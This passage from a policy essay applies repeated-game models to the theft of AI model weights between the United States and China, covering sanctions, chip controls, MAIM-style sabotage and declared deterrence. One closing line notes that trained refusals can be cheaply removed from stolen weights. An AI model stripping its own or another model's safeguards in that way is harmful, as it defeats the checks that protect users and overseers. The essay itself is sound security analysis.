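Suppose that the United States also improves its security after discovering the theft, so that China gains nothing more. China's payoff then falls to 2.9, just below the 3 it would get from restraint. The threshold for permanent punishment, (T − R)/(T − P), rises to 2/2.1, or about 0.95. A linked penalty, such as a sanction, can lower the threshold again.

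| American response to the theft | China's payoff afterwards | δ needed for restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Steals in return, but fails to stop further theft | 4.9 | No δ is enough |
| Stops further theft and steals in return | 2.9 | 0.95 |
| As above, with a linked penalty of 0.9 | 2.0 | 0.67 |
| As above, with a linked penalty of 1.9 | 1.0 | 0.50 |

A weak punishment deters even less when detection is uncertain. If China's δ is 0.99, a punishment that reduces its payoff to 1 deters theft even if the United States catches China in only 1 per cent of rounds. If the punishment reduces the payoff only to 2.9, the United States has to catch China in 20 per cent of rounds.

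The United States faces the opposite incentives, because it has little to gain by stealing Chinese models and China could retaliate by stealing American weights worth far more. If stealing gained it 0.1 points and Chinese retaliation cut its payoff to 1, the United States would hold back at any δ above about 0.05. China can therefore punish American theft, which Washington has little reason to commit anyway. But Washington cannot respond effectively to the Chinese theft it fears by stealing Chinese models, so Beijing, like the gunners on the Western Front, is less exposed to retaliation in kind.

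### What China could lose

China does have AI secrets that nobody can download. Published weights do not reveal the data or methods that produced them, and some models are closed or unreleased. Beijing evidently believes it has something to protect. In July The Straits Times reported that Chinese officials had discussed treating any leak or theft of proprietary AI technology as an offence under the national security law. In October two ministries proposed banning exports of 14 technologies and restricting exports of 26 more, across AI, biomedicine and solar power, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026).

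Turning those secrets into a punishment is harder. A stolen training method would hurt Chinese companies mainly if American companies used it, and Washington would then be doing what it has accused China of doing since 2014. Chinese chip designs are probably no more useful. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China's chip industry was probably many years behind, AsiaOne reported. American chipmakers would therefore learn little from its designs, although an intelligence service could search them for flaws.

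The theft that would hurt China most might be of a closed model that a Chinese agency used for hacking, since a copy would help the Americans find and repair the flaws it could exploit. But American spies would presumably want that model whether or not China had stolen anything, and the threat of retaliation deters theft only if the victim would otherwise hold back.

### Linking theft to chips and trade

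Washington therefore needs a punishment outside espionage, such as the sanctions it threatened in 2015. A penalty for stealing weights would have to be large, because the thief gets most of the benefit immediately. If Beijing thinks there is a one-in-four chance that Washington will discover the theft, identify the culprit and act, the harm from the penalty must be more than four times the model's value to China.

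Many of the obvious penalties are already in force. The most advanced chip that China may buy from the American company Nvidia is the second-tier H200, which requires a licence. Bessent said that Chinese buyers had ordered few H200s, so a threat to stop selling them would put little pressure on China. In the week of the November summit, the US Commerce Department tightened its controls further, including on Chinese customers who rent computing power in data centres abroad.

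As in the trade war, a penalty that China faces whether or not it steals gives it no reason to refrain. Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, was already on the Entity List when it released the model that worried the House committees. The listing did not stop the company's progress, and threatening to list it again would be meaningless. Z.AI's case is weaker evidence about companies that are not yet listed and still have American suppliers or investors to lose.

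Washington could still offer to lift an existing penalty if the theft stopped, but its chip restrictions are meant to slow China's military and AI industry, and a promise not to steal weights would remove neither concern. Concessions it has not yet granted are more promising. The two countries have proposed tariff cuts on about $30 billion of imports from each other, and according to AsiaOne, those cuts and the future of their tariff truce were likely to depend on the G20 meeting in mid-December. If Beijing wants these concessions enough, Washington could make them depend on restraint. It would then have to give up some other demands, because a concession that depends on many conditions does little to enforce any one of them.

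Apart from their use as punishment, chip controls may also discourage theft by making stolen weights less valuable, since a country with too few chips cannot serve a model to many customers. If this lowered the temptation from 5 to 4, the δ needed with a punishment payoff of 2.9 would fall slightly, from 0.95 to 0.91. The effect would be smaller for an intelligence service, which could use one stolen copy to search for software flaws without serving many customers.

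Another possible penalty is to ban Chinese models from the American market. American companies use many of them. The House report of 20 November says Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen to help handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash, a food delivery company, had deployed 25 families of Chinese models. But neither company had paid the Chinese developers anything. Under a ban, those developers would lose influence and perhaps future customers, but little current revenue. DoorDash, however, estimated it would need six months to replace just one model.

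This could change as Chinese companies try to earn more from their models. The House committees note that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Once American customers pay for Chinese models, Washington will have some revenue it can threaten to cut off.

### What China could do in reply

China can answer a trade penalty with one of its own, and use it to weaken the first. It refines most of the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets for cars, weapons and industrial machines. In October 2025 it announced broad controls on exporting them, then suspended the controls within weeks as part of a truce. In return, the United States suspended several measures, including a rule that extended the Entity List to companies majority-owned by those on it.

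Beijing can also retaliate in other ways. In April 2026 it ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up founded in China. It could also deny American companies new Chinese models. *Alibaba's open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google* (Zhang, 2026) reports three billion downloads of Qwen in six months, against 418 million for Google's open models and 227 million for Meta's. The gap is large, though downloads are a poor measure of use because one customer can download the same file many times.

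Still, China has less hold over these users than it would over buyers of a machine that needs spare parts. Airbnb runs its models on servers in the United States, so Beijing cannot delete them and can only withhold the next version. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, relays the House report's warning that removing Chinese models could take years and cost taxpayers billions. That would be a problem for a government that wanted to remove them, whether or not China tried to use them as leverage.

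Rare earths are the more serious threat because they make American punishment less credible. Suppose Washington can impose sanctions that take 1.9 points a round from China, but expects a reply that takes 2 from the United States. Sanctions can't recover the stolen weights, so a president concerned only with the present case would not impose them. They make sense only if the president thinks they will prevent enough future thefts to justify the American loss. If Beijing knows the president reasons this way, it may risk a first theft.

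### Threatening sabotage instead

China's data centres and training runs are vulnerable even if it publishes the finished models, which gives the United States something else to threaten. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes a well-known proposal for deterrence between AI powers that depends on such vulnerability. It calls this deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of the data company Scale AI.

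Hendrycks and colleagues start from what a state would do if its rival seemed close to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost every mental task. The rival might dominate everyone else if it kept control of such a system, and everyone would be in danger if it lost control. Other states would therefore rather sabotage the project than wait, and a government that expects this has less reason to bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues think the AI powers are already in this position, because sabotage is relatively easy and large data centres are hard to protect. They propose an escalation ladder, a list of increasingly severe responses.

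| Level of response | Examples in *Superintelligence Strategy* |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading AI developers' messages, getting into their devices |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing weights, degrading training runs, making chips fail more often |
| Overt sabotage | Deleting code, cyberattacks on data centres or power plants |
| Physical attack | Striking data centres or the power plants that supply them |
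| Broader hostilities | Attacking many data centres, threatening targets unrelated to AI |

On this ladder, stealing weights is one of the ways to respond to a dangerous project. Under MAIM, states are supposed to refrain from bidding for dominance, but not from stealing. Hendrycks and colleagues want to protect weights, but mainly from terrorists and other "rogue actors", and they expect rival states to spy on each other's laboratories. So MAIM would not by itself limit theft, and good security could even undermine MAIM. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, point out that security would have to be strong enough to keep out criminals and terrorists but weak enough for rival states to watch and sabotage each other's projects. A company would probably struggle to build such defences, because measures that stop Chinese spies from copying weights would often also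 stop them from observing or damaging a training run.

Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and favour an international halt to frontier AI development, also doubt that MAIM would be stable. MAIM requires each side to see what the other is building, which may be possible while training takes many thousands of advanced chips, but not if developers learn to do it with fewer. They rate the risk of war under a threat of sabotage as high. The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that states have an incentive to start a preventive war if they believe advanced AI will decide who dominates the world. But they do not reject deterrence altogether, and think carefully designed measures could be an alternative to an AI race.

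*Superintelligence Strategy* anticipates some of these objections. It recommends that states clarify the escalation ladder in advance, build data centres far from cities and accept inspections, so that rivals can distinguish a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial service. AI systems might eventually carry out the inspections and report only whether a site complied, without disclosing its secrets. States could try to hide data centres from attack by building them underground, but this could take three to five times as long as building ordinary ones, and rivals could sabotage them during construction. These answers are reasonable for today's huge sites, but inspections need an agreement, and MAIM appealed partly because it seemed to work without one.

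Sabotage is also a weaker deterrent when it is covert, because a government that does not know its rival has punished it will not change its behaviour. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs are unpredictable even without interference, which gives an attacker cover. Iran's engineers blamed faulty parts for the damage Stuxnet did, and an AI developer whose model turned out badly might blame its own code.

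Sabotage as a punishment for theft would hurt China enough to lower the threshold, but it would also break the limit that the two countries have most reason to share. China could retaliate against American data centres, which are larger and more valuable. A threat of sabotage would be believable against a project that seemed to endanger national survival, but much less so as a response to the theft of a model.

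### Announcing the penalty in advance

Washington could make milder threats more credible by saying beforehand that it would respond to the theft of weights. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) propose such a policy in *AI Security Priorities*, drawing on interviews and a workshop with leaders from industry, government and civil society. These leaders ranked a national deterrence strategy as the most important priority in AI security, but it was not on their list of the ten most cost-effective priorities.

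Under the proposal, a detailed and largely classified policy would guide the departments that have to respond to theft or sabotage. A shorter public declaration would commit the US government to consequences such as economic sanctions and diplomatic measures, without specifying which. The researchers argue that a foreign government may now consider theft an acceptable risk, because private companies own most of the weights and the US government has never said how it would respond if someone stole them. No government office is responsible for preparing a policy.

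A declaration could be precise about what would trigger a response and vague about the response itself. Precision about the trigger would help because American officials now call both distillation and the copying of weights "theft". But a vague penalty is easier to doubt. If Beijing saw only an even chance that Washington would impose the 1.9-point penalty in the earlier table, the δ needed for restraint would rise from 0.5 to 0.66.

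Gekker and colleagues acknowledge several difficulties. American agencies can usually identify the culprit in a major cyberattack, but proving it in public is harder. An overly rigid promise could force a president to escalate, and officials would have to decide what to do when the accused government disputed the evidence. Washington might also draw attention to how valuable and how poorly protected model weights are by announcing that they are vital to national security. This last worry seems the least serious, since Chinese intelligence surely already knows that frontier models are valuable.

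To back a declared threat to punish theft, Washington would need to have something left to withhold that China still wants. Officials would also have to avoid using that leverage in other disputes before a theft happened.

### If China closed its models or took the lead

Beijing may eventually give the United States more to retaliate against if it restricts access to Chinese AI. The Straits Times describes a proposal by Chinese legal experts, published in an official journal of the Supreme People's Court, to bar the most sensitive frontier models from public release or restrict them to domestic use. Webster thinks that cyber threats to China itself could persuade Beijing to tighten control. China's draft export rules from October cover 23 AI-related technologies. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that they would prohibit exports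 of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for discovering software flaws.

For now, Chinese companies are still releasing open models. Z.AI's GLM-5.3 was available to download when the draft came out, and DeepSeek and MiniMax completed the registration to release models openly and license them abroad, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). The draft would not cover foreigners who use Chinese models through a website or an app. China could therefore stop releasing weights openly and still sell access to its models, as American companies do.

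The following invented figures illustrate how the incentives might change, assuming that each victim stops further theft once it discovers the first one and that neither side adds a linked penalty.

| Situation | δ China needs to hold back | δ the United States needs to hold back |
|---|---|---|
| China is behind and publishes its best models | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| China is behind but closes them | 0.67 | 0.33 |
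| The two are level and both keep their models closed | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| China is ahead and keeps its models closed | 0.33 | 0.67 |

If China closed its best models, American users would lose access to free weights, but the United States could then make a meaningful threat to steal in return. It would also have more to steal, which would make American restraint harder to maintain. If China then took the lead, the United States would have a stronger motive for theft than China, and more computing power to use what it stole. American officials who now want heavy penalties for stealing weights might then have to justify their own intelligence agencies' theft of a Chinese model.

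## Are the players few, and do they expect to keep dealing with each other?

The worked examples so far have two players, and frontier AI comes fairly close to that. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one index of what models can do. By that measure, American developers made every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025, and Chinese models were some months behind.

However, these models belong to companies rather than to the two governments, and a company that loses its weights cannot impose sanctions or order espionage in return. It has to persuade its government that the loss is worth a quarrel. Beijing has to guess which thefts Washington would treat as an injury to the United States rather than as one company's misfortune.

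*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) argues that the distinction between company and state matters less than it seems. The US government already buys AI from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI for military use, and may become more closely involved with them. Rivals may also think the links are closer than they are. Chinese military researchers, for example, repeatedly connected the abilities of Google DeepMind, which built the Go-playing system AlphaGo, with American state power.

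### Thieves that neither government sent

If each government answers for its own companies, there are still only two players, but many others could steal a model. They include criminals, dishonest employees, contractors such as the group the FBI calls QTFY, and third states such as North Korea, whose agents already take IT jobs under cover.

Suppose that five groups outside Beijing's control each have a 5 per cent chance of stealing a developer's weights in a given year. The chance that at least one succeeds is 23 per cent, even if China holds back. If Washington blamed Beijing for every theft by these groups, then with δ at 0.9 the share of China's own thefts that Washington had to catch would rise from 11 per cent to 56 per cent.

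International law holds a state responsible for private hackers who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. A state also must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate another state's rights, but governments disagree about how much policing this requires online. A government can get around both rules, as it can the 2015 promise, by using hackers it can disown.

Washington could instead hold Beijing responsible for any theft of weights from Chinese territory. That would give Beijing a reason to control its contractors, but it would also punish Beijing for thefts it had tried to stop. Washington could compromise by reducing the penalty if Beijing arrested the thieves and secured the stolen copy. Beijing can probably exert some control, since Chinese hacking of American companies fell sharply after mid-2014, though some groups carried on as before.

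### If a theft is worth a few months

Whether the threat of punishment is enough depends on how long a stolen model stays valuable. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months from 2023 to 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. It also found that the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, were an average of four months behind the best closed ones in early 2026, an average gap of 8 points on the index. But the frontier has risen by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI, and at that rate 8 points would take about seven months rather than four, so these estimates could easily be wrong by a few months.

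Reports differ on whether China is catching up with the United States. In September, Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) said it was closing the gap. Two months later, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation. The gap also varies by skill. Kimi K3 was probably the most capable Chinese model in July, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. But Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that it scored 32.2 per cent overall in the American and British hacking tests, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the top American models.

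These comparisons leave out unreleased models, which may be further ahead. Some of China's catching up may also come from distillation. If so, a limit that stopped distillation would make American leads last longer and stolen weights more valuable.

Still, if rivals overtake each model within months, the prize for one theft is modest. If each round lasts a year, with the standard payoffs and a δ of 0.9, permanent restraint is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30 today. A thief gets 5 in the year of the theft, plus a one-time prize, and then 1 a year under permanent punishment, which is worth 9 today. Theft is therefore the better choice only if the prize exceeds 30 − 5 − 9 = 16, which is eight times the yearly difference between the payoffs from mutual restraint and mutual defection.

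Suppose a stolen model is worth 0.3 points for each month it saves the thief. Saving seven months is then worth 2.1 points, and saving 14 months is worth about 4.1, both far below the limit.

### If a theft could settle the race

The calculation changes if AI can do AI research, because a developer with a slightly better model could then improve it faster, and its lead would grow instead of shrinking. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is reached when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The project has since shortened its timelines further.

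A thief would catch up but not pull ahead, because the American developer would keep the original model and have more chips to run it on. But catching up might be gain enough for a state that otherwise expected to lose permanently. At 0.3 points a month, a permanent gain is worth 36, and a 50 per cent chance of one is worth 18, still above the limit of 16.

The expected end of the race also weakens the threat of later punishment. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance each year that one side wins for good, after which earlier thefts no longer affect either side's payoffs. Then δ falls from 0.9 to 0.63, and the largest prize at which restraint still holds falls from 16 to about 1.4. Even a model that saved the thief seven months would be worth stealing.

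Defenders of restraint can reply that the two countries deal with each other on more than AI. The countries will go on trading, and a theft could damage that trade for years. The last column of the table shows the result if a thief also loses 1 point a year in other dealings, starting the year after the theft and continuing however the AI race ends.

| Chance each year that the race ends | Largest prize restraint withstands | Largest prize if other dealings also suffer |
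|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0 | 25.0 |
| 10% | 6.5 | 15.5 |
| 20% | 3.1 | 12.1 |
| 30% | 1.4 | 10.4 |
| 40% | 0.3 | 9.3 |

Other dealings make a large difference, especially when the race seems likely to end soon. But if the winner became powerful enough to dictate the terms of trade, the loser could no longer punish it, so the last column would be too optimistic.

A 30 per cent chance each year means roughly even odds that the race ends within two years. The forecasts do not imply odds that high, because AI could automate research without giving either country a permanent victory. But a government that wrongly feared the race was nearly over would have the same reason to steal as if it were right.

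### When a spy would use access to a network

A spy with access to a developer's network can copy the weights now or save the access for later. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, modelled this kind of choice in terms of stakes, persistence and stealth. The stakes are what the attacker would gain by using the access today. Persistence is the chance that the access will still work next year if left unused, and stealth is the chance that it will still work if used. The attacker knows today's stakes but only the odds of future ones, so the best plan is to wait until the stakes reach some threshold.

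Let *p* be the chance that the stakes reach the threshold in a given year, and *G* the average gain when they do. The access is then worth

*pG* / [1 − δ × persistence + *p*δ × (persistence − stealth)]

and the best threshold is the one that makes this value largest. High persistence favours waiting, because the access will probably still be there later. High stealth favours acting, because the attacker can probably use the access again.

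The table applies the formula to invented figures for an AI developer's network, with δ at 0.9. Each year's stakes are equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6 in one column, and 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 in the other, where rare opportunities are worth far more than ordinary ones.

| Use of the access | Persistence | Stealth | Threshold, stakes of 1 to 6 | Threshold, stakes of 1 to 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
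| Reading messages | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2 | 4 |
| Copying the weights | 0.9 | 0.1 | 4 | 16 |
| Copying the weights before the access disappears | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1 | 4 |

A spy whose access seems secure should therefore read messages often but wait for an exceptional model before copying several terabytes, which is much harder to hide. If nobody has stolen a developer's weights, its rivals may be waiting rather than showing restraint. Axelrod and Iliev similarly warn defenders not to judge their vulnerability by what happens when the stakes are low.

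Better security can also make a theft happen sooner. The researchers argued that as more people search for unknown software flaws, each flaw stays usable for less time, so attackers use it sooner. When they wrote, only about 3 to 5 per cent of the flaws found in two major web browsers were independently rediscovered within three years. AI models that find flaws quickly probably make a spy's access much less lasting, and a spy who expects to lose access next month may copy whatever model is there now.

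The model leaves out the victim's response, which is easy to add as a penalty. If stakes ran from 1 to 6 and the attacker lost 2 points to retaliation after each use, the threshold in the last row would rise from 1 to 3. The penalty would prevent the least valuable thefts, but the most valuable ones would still be worthwhile. The model also treats each year's stakes as unrelated to the previous year's. A spy who expects every new AI model to be more valuable than the one before has more reason to wait.

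One of the researchers' examples shows how hard stealth is to estimate. In 2010 China stopped exporting rare earths to Japan during a dispute over a detained fishing captain, and Japan released him within three days. Axelrod and Iliev thought China had wasted its leverage on a minor dispute, because other countries then invested in their own production. But China was able to use the same threat against the United States in 2025.

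### Would a shared danger hold them back?

Both governments say they worry about the dangers of advanced AI, which might seem a reason for mutual restraint. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a danger both sides share may not restrain either. His model concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could perform any mental task a human can. The first state to deploy AGI pays a cost *I* and gets its whole value *V*, provided that it works safely, which has probability π. Otherwise a catastrophe costs both states *D*. The two states can expect

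First to deploy: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

Second: −(1 − π)*D*

The expected loss from the catastrophe is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a state compares them. Going first is better whenever π*V* is greater than *I*, however large *D* is. If *V* is 100, π is 0.5, *D* is 200 and *I* is 10, the state that goes first expects −60 and the other expects −100. Each state would rather deploy than come second, although deployment leaves both worse off than if neither deployed. If *D* were ten times as large, going first would still be better by 40 points.

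Tan uses the term "suicide region" for cases in which states deploy despite an expected loss. Nuclear deterrence is different because a state that refrains from attacking can expect to survive, so the more destructive a war would be, the more reason the state has to hold back.

Tan's paper is about deploying AGI, but a state that expected to come second would have a similar motive to steal its rival's model. Punishment could still be useful under this argument, because retaliation for theft falls on the thief alone and so does not cancel out. Tan's remedies include a financial penalty that only the state deploying an unsafe system would pay, but he accepts that a state facing total defeat might pay even a large penalty.

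The cancellation also depends on the strong assumption that the rival is certain to deploy if the first state waits. If the chance were only 50 per cent, the expected payoff from waiting in the example would be −50 instead of −100, which is better than the −60 from going first. A larger catastrophe would then strengthen the case for waiting. Tan describes a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon that is set before the race begins. In that model, restraint becomes stable once the harm from unsafe AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it implausible that a rival is certain to race, and argue that a state can influence whether its rival races.

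Tan also assumes that the loser gets almost nothing. In the example, going second is the better choice if the second state can expect more than 40 per cent of AGI's value. Leads of four to 14 months suggest that the winner does not take everything, though they are evidence only about the models released so far.

### What the leader could promise

Tan suggests that the leading state could promise its rival a share of the gains. The leader could also promise not to use its advantage to destroy or dominate other countries. Patell and Guest examine how the United States could make that promise believable. They want to prevent a rival from starting a war to stop American AI, but a rival that felt less threatened would also have less reason to steal it. The promise would not reduce theft for commercial gain.

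Governments usually keep promises partly because they will need other countries later. That reason weakens if AI makes the United States so powerful that it no longer needs them. American leaders may also change, or become more aggressive once they have the power to dominate. Spending money to show good intentions proves little, because a government planning to dominate others would also spend it to avoid being attacked while it was still vulnerable. Patell and Guest think placing assets in escrow is more promising, because the United States would lose them if it broke its word. But the assets might have to be enormous to outweigh what it could gain.

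A promise can reduce the danger China sees without being completely convincing. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that AI could give a country decisive power, a 50 per cent chance that, if so, the United States would get that power first, and a 50 per cent chance that the United States would then use it against China. The overall danger is 12.5 per cent. If American assurances halved the last figure, the danger would fall to about 6 per cent. If Beijing expected to catch up eventually, the promise would need to last only until then.

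Patell and Guest also propose that developers write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. Beijing could not easily check that the models followed these instructions, or that the United States had no secret model without them. Anyone with the weights can also cheaply remove a model's trained refusals, so Beijing would need to keep checking. The more closely Chinese inspectors examined American models, the harder it would be to keep the weights and training methods secret from them.
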